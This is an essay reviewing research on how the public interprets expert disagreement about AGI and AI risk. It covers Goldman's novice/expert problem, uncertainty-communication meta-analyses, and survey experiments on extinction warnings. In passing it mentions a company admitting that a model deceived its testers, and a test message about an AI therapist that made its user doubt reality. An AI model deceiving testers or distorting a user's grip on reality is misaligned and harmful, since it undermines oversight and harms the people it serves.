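The ratio also equals 1 if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions but does so regardless of whether they are true, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It counts as evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistakes, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasoning.

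In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he denies that an opinion adopted from someone else is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to sympathise with Coady is that people choose whom to follow. If many engineers who have worked with a researcher adopt her view of where AI is heading, their choice is some evidence about her judgement, even if none of them has checked the view.

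AI experts' opinions are only partly independent. They read the same papers and meet at the same conferences, and many of the best known have worked for the same few companies. The 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey therefore provide much less evidence than 2,778 separate investigations would. Goldman thinks a novice might reasonably go by numbers when almost all the other experts take one side, but he says this is rare. In the University College London survey, only a bare majority agreed that AGI is inevitable, which gives a novice little basis for choosing a side.

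Credentials are another form of agreement, since a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with a newcomer's knowledge and methods. They can help people spot an impostor, but they are little help in choosing between two accomplished researchers such as Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. They may also certify the wrong skill. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone can train a model, but poor evidence that they can forecast the labour market. Nobody has a qualification in how superintelligence behaves, because no superintelligence has existed to study.

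An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no clear interest more than a rival who has one. He adds that a whole field can share a bias, for instance if its members habitually overstate their evidence to attract funding.

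A novice who trusts only disinterested experts will rule out too many people on AGI. Company leaders and their suppliers have billions of dollars at stake. Safety researchers work in a field whose funding depends on others taking the danger seriously, and a professor who has spent years predicting that the current approach will fail has a reputation to protect. These interests differ greatly in size. But the people with the least to gain also tend to work furthest from the most advanced systems, so a novice who listens only to them gets less informed advice.

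Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Hardly anyone in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something most people don't. A novice can therefore identify an expert without becoming one, and can extend some trust to the people that expert has trained.

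Some AI forecasts can be checked like this. Anyone can look up whether a model passed a given test by a given date, as Todd did. He found that superforecasters did worse on AI than company leaders, so a good record in one subject may not carry over to another. Predicting what AGI would do to society is a further step beyond predicting test scores, and nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting human extinction. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed that even the arrival of AGI was less visible than an eclipse.

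*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up on the problem, though it agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the underlying issue themselves. For AGI, the proposal seems half right. A newspaper reader can use Goldman's tests to decide whom to discount, such as a chip supplier who announces AGI without defining it, but the tests will rarely show her which of two serious researchers to believe. If the two give very different chances of AGI by 2040 and she can't tell which of them knows more, she can reasonably adopt an estimate somewhere near the middle instead of choosing between them.

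### Incompetence, bias or a complicated world

People who hear that experts disagree also form a view of why, and that view affects how they respond. Someone who thinks the experts are incompetent can ignore them all. Someone who thinks one side is biased can try to work out which, and someone who thinks the question is hard might become less confident herself.

Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, investigated these explanations using 56 forecasts like those in the news, eight each on health, politics, terrorism, climate change, economics, crime and the environment. One was about whether Miami would be entirely under water within 50 years, and another was about the number of bicycle thefts in a large city six months later. None was about AI. The 342 participants, from an American web panel, each saw one forecast on each subject and rated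 how often experts disagree about such things, how complex and how random the underlying process is, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and willing to admit uncertainty the experts are.

The researchers inferred how people explain expert disagreement without asking them directly. They averaged the ratings for each forecast and checked which ratings rose or fell with perceived disagreement. If the forecasts that seemed most disputed were also those whose experts seemed least competent, they took this to mean that people were blaming incompetence. They split the participants by their scores on reasoning and number tests, and separately by their self-reported knowledge of each subject.

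| Group | Ratings that went with more perceived disagreement | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lower test scores | Less competent experts | 11% |
| Higher test scores | More complexity, more randomness, more biased experts | 46% |
| Little claimed knowledge | Less competent experts | 20% |
| Some or a lot of claimed knowledge | More biased experts | 25% |

People with higher test scores, who also tended to have more education, attributed disputes between experts to bias, and were the only group to also attribute them to the world being complex and random. People who said they knew a subject attributed disputes only to bias. Test scores and claimed knowledge were unrelated.

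This evidence is indirect. A person who already considers a group of experts incompetent may expect them to disagree, in which case the belief in their incompetence came before the perceived dispute. The 11% for people with lower test scores is also a weak pattern. Researchers who asked people directly got different answers. In an earlier American study that Dieckmann and colleagues describe, 55% of participants chose all three reasons offered: incompetence, self-interest and lack of scientific knowledge. In Finland, more educated people blamed self-interest for disputes about food additives, while less educated people thought the facts were hard to establish.

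Two of the same researchers later cast doubt on how much knowledge and ability matter. In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) developed a questionnaire that asks people directly how often various things cause scientific disputes. The answers fell into three groups: scientists' methods and competence, their interests and values, and the complexity of the subject. Political ideology, belief in conspiracy theories and general trust in science predicted people's answers better than their knowledge or skills did. In an earlier study by the pair, people who distrust scientists rated nearly every explanation as more likely, which seems to reflect a general grievance more than a judgment about what causes disputes. They also mention a German experiment in which participants put more weight on the scientists' motives when one worked in industry and the other at a university,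 as is the case in many disputes about AGI.

Nobody has shown that the 2015 pattern applies to AGI. If it does, people who follow AI news will mostly suspect bias, and people who don't will mostly doubt the experts' competence. Dieckmann and colleagues considered six reasons for disagreement, but not the possibility that experts are using the same word for different things, which matters a great deal for AGI. People who don't think of that possibility will attribute a dispute about definitions to incompetence or dishonesty.

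### What hearing about disagreement does

Experts can convey uncertainty without disagreeing with each other. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) sorted ways of conveying uncertainty into four kinds and collected the experiments on each. They found 68 experiments in 48 publications, with 38,947 participants in total. Each experiment compared people who read a message that mentioned uncertainty with people who read a version that did not. Gustafson and Rice counted an effect as negative if the uncertainty made people believe the message less, find it or its source less credible, or feel less inclined to follow its advice.

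| Kind of uncertainty | What it might sound like for AGI | Effects in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient: a known gap in knowledge | Nobody has tested the system on most kinds of office work | Mixed |
| Technical: a range, probability or margin of error | There is a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 | Positive or none |
| Consensus: experts or findings conflict | One researcher says AGI is here and another says it is not | Often negative |
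| Scientific: any knowledge may be revised | Later research may overturn what we now believe about intelligence | Few studies, mostly positive or none |

Most of the negative effects came from consensus uncertainty, meaning disagreement among experts, and Gustafson and Rice report that it never had a positive effect. They suggest that people dislike conflict more than vagueness. A simpler explanation is that only with consensus uncertainty do readers learn that some expert thinks the claim is wrong, which is a good reason to believe it less.

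Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which disagreement among experts, which they call consensus uncertainty, had a negative effect, but this pattern is less alarming than it sounds. In seven of them, the only significant effect across all participants was that people thought scientists were less certain, or felt less certain themselves, which means they had understood the message. The table also includes an experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge, so it is a little too strong to say that disagreement never has a positive effect.

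People's existing opinions can reverse the effect of expert disagreement. In one experiment, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents less supportive. In another, participants read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. A larger majority increased support for the policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among people who didn't, perhaps because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. The effect also varied by topic in an experiment by Gustafson and Rice, where expert disagreement did some harm when the subject was climate change but none when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery.

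Counting positive and negative results doesn't show how large the effects are. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled results from 43 articles and treated deficient and scientific uncertainty as one type. Consensus uncertainty made people's attitudes slightly less favourable to what the message supported (d = −0.12) and had no significant effect on credibility. Technical uncertainty, which looked harmless in the earlier review, had an effect of −0.15 on attitudes, though only three studies measured this.

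If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.12 standard deviations means that about 55% of the people who read about the disagreement have a less favourable attitude than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the two groups' averages would differ by 0.18 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to −0.25, so the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

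The contrast between attitudes and credibility may also be an artifact of the significance test. The estimate for credibility was −0.08, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.02. That interval includes the estimate for attitudes, −0.12, so the data don't show that disagreement harms attitudes but not credibility. Both effects are small, and either could be zero. Disagreement did make the topic seem more uncertain to people (d = 0.41).

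Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies of uncertainty in general and similarly found no overall effect on trust in the source, with 23 showing no effect in either direction. Most of the 28 studies used fictitious situations with no real communicator, so they are a weak guide to how people respond to someone like Sam Altman, about whom many already have an opinion. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected uncertainty to reduce people's trust in evidence that fitted their existing beliefs, and report that the effect does depend on that fit.

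None of these averages measures anxiety, which commentators often assume disagreement causes. The closest evidence in Gustafson and Rice's review is a mammography experiment with 1,474 participants, in which conflicting information produced more negative emotional reactions and less favourable attitudes. But someone reading about mammography may have to decide whether to have a scan, while most people who read that experts disagree about AGI have no decision to make.

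Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment in which conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists. Trust fell more when researchers or findings contradicted each other than when one source changed its own guidance. Gretton and Mastroianni advise health officials to present a united front when they do agree. AI researchers could do this on only a few questions, but they could often express their uncertainty differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts individually gave wide ranges, so "even the experts are unsure, and most would give you a range of decades" is at least as accurate as "experts clash over AGI".

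### One expert from each side

News reports tend to make disagreements between experts look more even than they are. Critics of climate journalism call it false balance when a programme gives equal time to two positions although nearly all the experts hold one of them. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested whether reporters can correct this impression by saying how many experts are on each side.

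Koehler used the opinions of a panel of economists convened by the University of Chicago. According to The Narwhal, 93 of them agreed that a carbon tax would be an effective way to cut emissions, 5 were uncertain and 2 disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 agreed, 27 were uncertain and 36 disagreed. All the participants saw the numbers for issues like these, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Koehler then asked everyone how much the experts agreed, and stressed that he wanted the experts' opinions rather than the participants' own.

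Participants who had read the comments saw less of a difference between the issues on which economists were nearly unanimous and those on which they were split. Even with the correct figures in front of them, they overestimated the disagreement about the carbon tax. Koehler got a similar result with film critics' reviews. He left the films unnamed so that participants couldn't rely on their own opinions, which makes it unlikely that politics explains the result.

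He isn't sure what explains the effect. The dissenter may have had a good argument, or the dispute itself may make the question feel open. He suggests that hearing from one person makes a position more vivid than a figure in a table does. One dissenter and one member of the majority then seem evenly matched, regardless of how the other 98 are divided in the table.

The danger is a bit different for AGI, because few majorities are as large as the one on carbon taxes. The nearest are the roughly three-quarters of AAAI members who doubted that scaling up would produce AGI, and the similar share of Field's respondents who thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A debate with one speaker on each side would hide both majorities. More often, a two-sided debate hides the views in between. If a programme invites Yampolskiy and LeCun to discuss extinction, both are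 real experts with real opinions, but neither gives the 5% or 10% estimate of the median respondent in the 2023 survey. A viewer would see that experts are sharply divided, but not that a great many of them think disaster is unlikely and still worry about it.

### Experts with something to sell

Goldman thought a novice should take an expert's interests into account. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do. Participants read 16 very short news articles based on real findings from *Science* and *Nature*, such as that northern black swifts fly higher on moonlit nights. In each article, one scientist made the claim and another called it "debatable". The researchers varied whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and had a vested interest. For example, a biomedical scientist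 who disputed a finding might work at a university or for a company that makes weight-loss pills. In other articles, the dissenter's interest was in a rival theory.

The experiment was run three times, with 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people recruited online from 22 countries, and 105 Australians recruited online. Participants rated how far they believed the claim, from 0 to 10. Among the students, average belief was 6.06 when the dissenter had a vested interest and 5.67 when the dissenter had none (d = 0.21), and only the more scientifically literate students distinguished between the two. In the other two samples, the dissenter's interest had no detectable effect on belief in the claim or on trust in the scientist who made it. The dissenter's expertise had a small effect on belief in all three samples.

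The third experiment also measured how much people trusted the dissenter. Trust averaged 3.96 for dissenters with a vested interest and 4.95 for those without one (d = 0.40). Working in the wrong field reduced trust more (d = 0.93). So people noticed the vested interest and trusted the dissenter less because of it, but they did not find the original claim more credible.

The effect on belief might have been small for mundane reasons. Participants correctly identified whether there was a conflict of interest in about 12 of the 16 articles, compared with about 14 for expertise. The dissenter contributed only one sentence, and few people feel strongly about swifts. Knowing about a vested interest could at most have reversed the drop in belief caused by the dissent. The experiments can't show how large that drop was, because every article included a dissenter.

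Even so, the difference between judging a person and judging a claim is relevant to AGI. Polls show that the public has little trust in the leaders of AI companies, and van Antwerpen and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Britain and America trusted scientists less if they worked in private industry. But the third experiment suggests that this distrust doesn't necessarily lead people to discount what the companies say about AGI. A person can tell a pollster that she doesn't trust Altman and still think, after watching an interview with him, that AGI must be close.

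How much people should discount AI companies' claims depends on what the companies gain from them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that even the companies' warnings are a form of promotion. O'Sullivan points out that the people who talk most about catastrophe, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, are racing to build what they warn about. In O'Sullivan's account, the warnings present them as reluctant but indispensable guardians. They also imply that the product is very powerful, which helps justify the valuations of companies that have yet to show they can support themselves. And they shift attention from people AI already affects, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance, to a disaster that may never happen. If AGI is coming anyway and rivals are less careful, going faster can even look like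 the responsible choice.

O'Sullivan's main example is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, Altman returned, and members of the board resigned. The episode is good evidence that a board with a public-interest mission could not control a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. It is weaker evidence about whether the warnings were sincere, because a person can believe a technology is dangerous and still want to be the one who builds it.

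Having a motive for saying something doesn't make it false. Goldman advises people who hear from an interested witness to look for others, and there are many among the researchers in the 2023 survey, including some who had hardly thought about the subject before. O'Sullivan writes that the superintelligence story "has very little to do with any scientific consensus". That is fair if the story is that superintelligence is certain and imminent, but wrong about the narrower claim that the risk is worth taking seriously, which a reader could accept without believing anything Altman says. Setting the companies aside does make existential risk less prominent, though, since few of the mostly academic researchers in the University College London survey named it as their greatest worry.

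The two sides disagree about whether a warning hurts the company that issues it. In the cancer-drug research, company-funded studies rarely reached unfavourable conclusions, so one that did would be worth noticing. An AI company that calls its own technology dangerous seems to be in the same position, because it risks frightening customers and inviting regulation. O'Sullivan would answer that nobody buys a drug because it is dangerous, but calling AI dangerous can be a way of telling investors that it is powerful.

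How skeptical to be of an AI company's statement depends on what the company gains or loses by making it. "AGI will arrive next year" attracts money, and the company loses nothing by saying it, so it deserves the most skepticism. An admission that a particular model deceived its testers deserves much less, because it makes the product look less reliable. A general warning about extinction falls in between, because it makes the technology sound powerful but also gives governments a reason to restrict it.

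Jacob Coxon published his warning as he resigned, so promotion is a poor explanation for it. A former employee may have other motives, such as wanting an audience, but he no longer has a product to sell. Coxon reported that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. He was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, which counts against the idea that the fear is a marketing line. His account is weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because he formed his own views among those colleagues.

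## Experiments on AI forecasts, warnings and public opinion

Coxon's resignation posts reached a huge audience, but its size doesn't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Several teams have used survey experiments to measure how forecasts, arguments and news stories about AI affect people's opinions. Most of the effects they found were small, and a few are hard to explain.

### Forecasts of when AI will take people's jobs

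In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they think it will arrive soon. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected job-threatening AI by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and that it could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

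Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for the policies, according to the abstract of the resulting article, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, concern about technological unemployment was higher than in the control group, but support for the policies was no different. Of the three forecasts, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, this was worry about job loss within the next decade, and the 2060 forecast raised it more than the 2026 forecast did.

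It is strange that a forecast for 36 years away made people more anxious about the next ten. Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date seemed more credible, though they did not test this. Their explanation is reasonable for the 2026 text, which predicted that AI would upend workplaces in under three years, when readers' own workplaces looked much as they always had. But it does not explain why the later forecast made people worry about the next decade. Someone who fully believes that AI will replace workers in 2060 has no obvious reason to fear for her job before 2034, unless she also assumes that the losses will build up gradually.

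Chance could produce the same pattern. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a gap between one forecast group and the control group would need to be about d = 0.11 to be significant. Pooling the three forecast groups lowers that threshold to about 0.09. If all three texts had the same true effect of 0.1, the pooled comparison could easily be significant while only one of the three separate comparisons was. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 also don't show that the two texts had different effects. If chance explains the pattern, people became slightly more worried because they read that experts think AI could replace teachers and nurses, and the date hardly mattered.

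A repeat of the experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly attributing the 2026 forecast to sources that people trust more or less. If credibility matters, the version from the most trusted source should cause the most worry. The result on policy is firmer. The pooled comparison would probably have detected a shift of 0.13 standard deviations or more in support for a basic income, so one short text about job-replacing AI does very little, at least straight away, to increase Americans' support for one.

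### Arguments for catastrophe, with and without replies

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave their estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

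In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 80 times. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the 500-person poll, 20% of participants (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate and 15% (roughly 75) lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 7% of the time.

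The counterarguments probably explain the reversal, as AI Impacts believes, but the evidence is weak. The first poll had only 40 participants, and AI Impacts compared two separate polls instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. If the effect is real, it limits what we can learn about the public from one-sided experiments, because people who follow the news seldom hear a case for AI risk without also hearing someone dismiss it.

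Other results suggest that many of the answers were close to random. The music argument ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but third from top for how compelling people found it. People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that showed ranges, perhaps because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. With a slider, more people raised their estimate and more people lowered it, probably partly because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

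The appeal to expert opinion, the argument campaigners use most in public, was the least effective. Participants were told that experts give substantial credence, such as 5%, to human extinction. A reader who commented on the results pointed out the likely problem, which is that most participants were already more worried than that. Their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so it would be sensible for most of them to lower their estimates after hearing the experts' figure. A study could easily test this by telling some people that experts say 5% and others that a particular expert says 50%, as Irving does.

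Distrust might also have played a part. In a survey by researchers affiliated with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. But that wouldn't obviously count against an AI scientist who urges caution. Expert opinion may also have come last by chance. With only about 45 people per argument, the margin of error on a share of 20% is about 12 points either way.

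Frightening people about AI may also make them trust sources less. *The hype effect*, a preprint on exaggerated news about AI science, found that more anxious readers gave lower credibility ratings to every kind of source. This is a correlation, so the anxiety may have made readers suspicious, or people who already distrust scientists and journalists may be more anxious about AI.

### A public talk at Harvard

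The largest shifts towards worry came from a live event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

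About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but it could only move in large jumps because the ranges were so wide.

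| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The downward shift among self-described experts came from two people. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people who have just changed their minds may decide that they hadn't known much about the subject before.

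Self-selection is a serious limitation. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk at about 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts polls and 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The 15 newcomers, who knew little about the argument, started at about the same level as everyone else, so they too were already very worried. Their initial worry doesn't explain why their estimates rose further, but it makes them a poor guide to how people who had not chosen to come would respond to Soares.

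The event also had no control group. Attendees answered the same questions twice within about an hour, the second time just after the speaker had argued for one answer, and some may have felt they ought to move towards it even though the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If unimpressed attendees were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience was. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the paper and the book under discussion, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

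Still, objections did not turn the Harvard audience against the argument, whereas they seem to have turned respondents against it in the first AI Impacts poll. Soares could answer each objection at Harvard, but in the poll the counterarguments came last and went unanswered. The commenter on the AI Impacts results had suggested following each counterargument with a response, to see whether people react to an objection's substance or merely to its existence. The two audiences differed in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether replies make a difference, but an experiment that randomly varied whether objections or replies came last could.

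### Why extinction is a hard message to sell

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement and why, and 31% disagreed.

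In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities categorized the reasons people gave for disagreeing with the statement. The most common, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Fewer said that people would always control AI (9%) or that the fear came from science fiction (3%), and two people objected that AI has no body. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems came first (43% vs. 28%), and many of them mentioned climate change.

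Some of this disagreement may come from the statement's wording. It ranks AI beside nuclear war, so people who think AI is dangerous, but less so than nuclear war, have a reason to reject it. Rethink Priorities raises this possibility but notes that it can't tell from its data whether the comparison makes anyone less concerned about AI itself. People's explanations also don't reliably show what would change their minds. If "not yet" were many people's real reason, an earlier date should worry them more, but the earliest date in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not significantly increase worry.

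In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who want the public to demand regulation of AI, tested which warnings might move people to act, for example by signing a petition. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18. Respondents picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second-last in most groups of respondents, but fourth among those aged 18 to 24.

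This method produces a clear ranking because it forces people to choose, but it doesn't measure how much any message persuades them. The ranking would look the same whether every message persuaded people or none did. Nobody had to sign anything, either. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could greatly lower its score. Trippenbach and colleagues report that this happened to mental health, whose score fell because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

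Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons for the failure of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test measured none of these. Nuclear war is an obvious counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* depicted mass death and still affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. That reply is fair, but it abandons most of the argument about death and relies on lack of experience instead. The AI Impacts polls weakly support the explanation based on experience, because the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, and arguments about dangerous new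 agents raised them less.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Like O'Sullivan, many critics say that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in content but not in tone.

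Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect on views of immediate harms was less consistent. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

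Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be likely to pass the usual significance test by luck, so the researchers applied a stricter one, and the 0.42-point drop narrowly failed it. The p-value reported for the third experiment implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but one as large as the second experiment suggested is unlikely. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

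The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in online panel, and the researchers balanced them only for ideology and gender. A greater limitation is that participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time or a foundation with limited funds has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, regulation and whose expertise institutions listen to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make its documented harms less visible, a claim that no survey of individuals could test.

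### Good news, bad news and both together

Longer and more varied messages can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication*, about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some also read one of two mock news articles of about 400 words. One article described how AI would improve health care, make streets safer and personalise teaching. The other covered the same subjects but focused on errors, surveillance and lost skills. On a seven-point scale, the optimistic article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.40 points and the pessimistic one lowered them by 0.80.

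The pessimistic article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, whereas Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change policy preferences. But the questions were quite different, and it is easier to agree that regulation matters than to support a universal basic income.

The comparison with the control group is weaker because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so this rule could not apply to it. The final sample had 829 and 877 people in the two reading groups and 1,330 in the control group. If impatient people think differently about AI, removing them from only two of the three groups partly undoes the random assignment. The comparison between the two reading groups is more reliable because the same rule applied to both, and the gap between them is large, at 1.2 points.

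Neither set of readers saw the other side's case, though newspaper readers often see both. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, included people who saw both sides. In March 2020, they randomly gave 1,936 Americans one of four introductions to AI. The first contained only a definition. The second added that, according to some, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The third instead added that, according to others, AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. The fourth included both statements in random order.

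Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.50 among people who read neither sentence, 2.59 with the hopeful one, 2.41 with the frightening one and 2.55 with both. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening groups was significant (d = 0.17). Some participants also saw pictures, which had no clear effect alone but seemed to strengthen the effect of a matching sentence. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the frightening sentence beside images of Skynet and Ultron, the murderous AIs of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films.

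People who read both sentences supported AI about as much as those who read neither, so the conflict did not make them noticeably more hostile to AI. But "some say" could refer to anyone, not necessarily experts, and the two sentences don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could solve many problems and still be dangerous. Bingaman and colleagues asked about support for AI, not about worry or trust in experts.

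### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people are told that AI experts agree or disagree about AGI and then measured their anxiety. The belief that expert disagreement makes the public anxious has therefore not been tested directly for AGI. Studies of more familiar subjects, such as vaccines and red meat, can't substitute for such a test.

Such an experiment would have to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of alarming content. If people become worried after reading that one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% and another at 10%, they may be reacting to the 90% estimate rather than to the disagreement. Researchers could use fictional panels of ten experts, like panels A and B earlier, and vary only their estimates.

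| Group | Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All low | All ten say 10% |
| All high | All ten say 90% |
| Shared uncertainty | All ten say 50% and that nobody can be sure |
| Disagreement | Five say 10% and five say 90% |
| No estimates | A text of the same length about AI research |

If disagreement adds nothing of its own, people who read about it should be about as worried as the average of those who read only the low figure and those who read only the high one:

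effect of disagreement = worry(disagreement) − ½ × [worry(all low) + worry(all high)]

Suppose worry on a seven-point scale averages 3.4 in the low group, 4.6 in the high group, 4.0 in the disagreement group and 3.5 among people who saw no estimates. A researcher who compared only the last two groups would conclude that disagreement causes worry, but the formula gives zero because 4.0 is midway between the low and high groups. If the disagreement group averaged 4.5 instead, people would be reacting almost as though the gloomier experts were right. An average of 3.5 would suggest that they took the dispute as a reason to dismiss the danger. Comparing disagreement with shared uncertainty would show whether conflict between experts worries people more than hearing that none of them knows.

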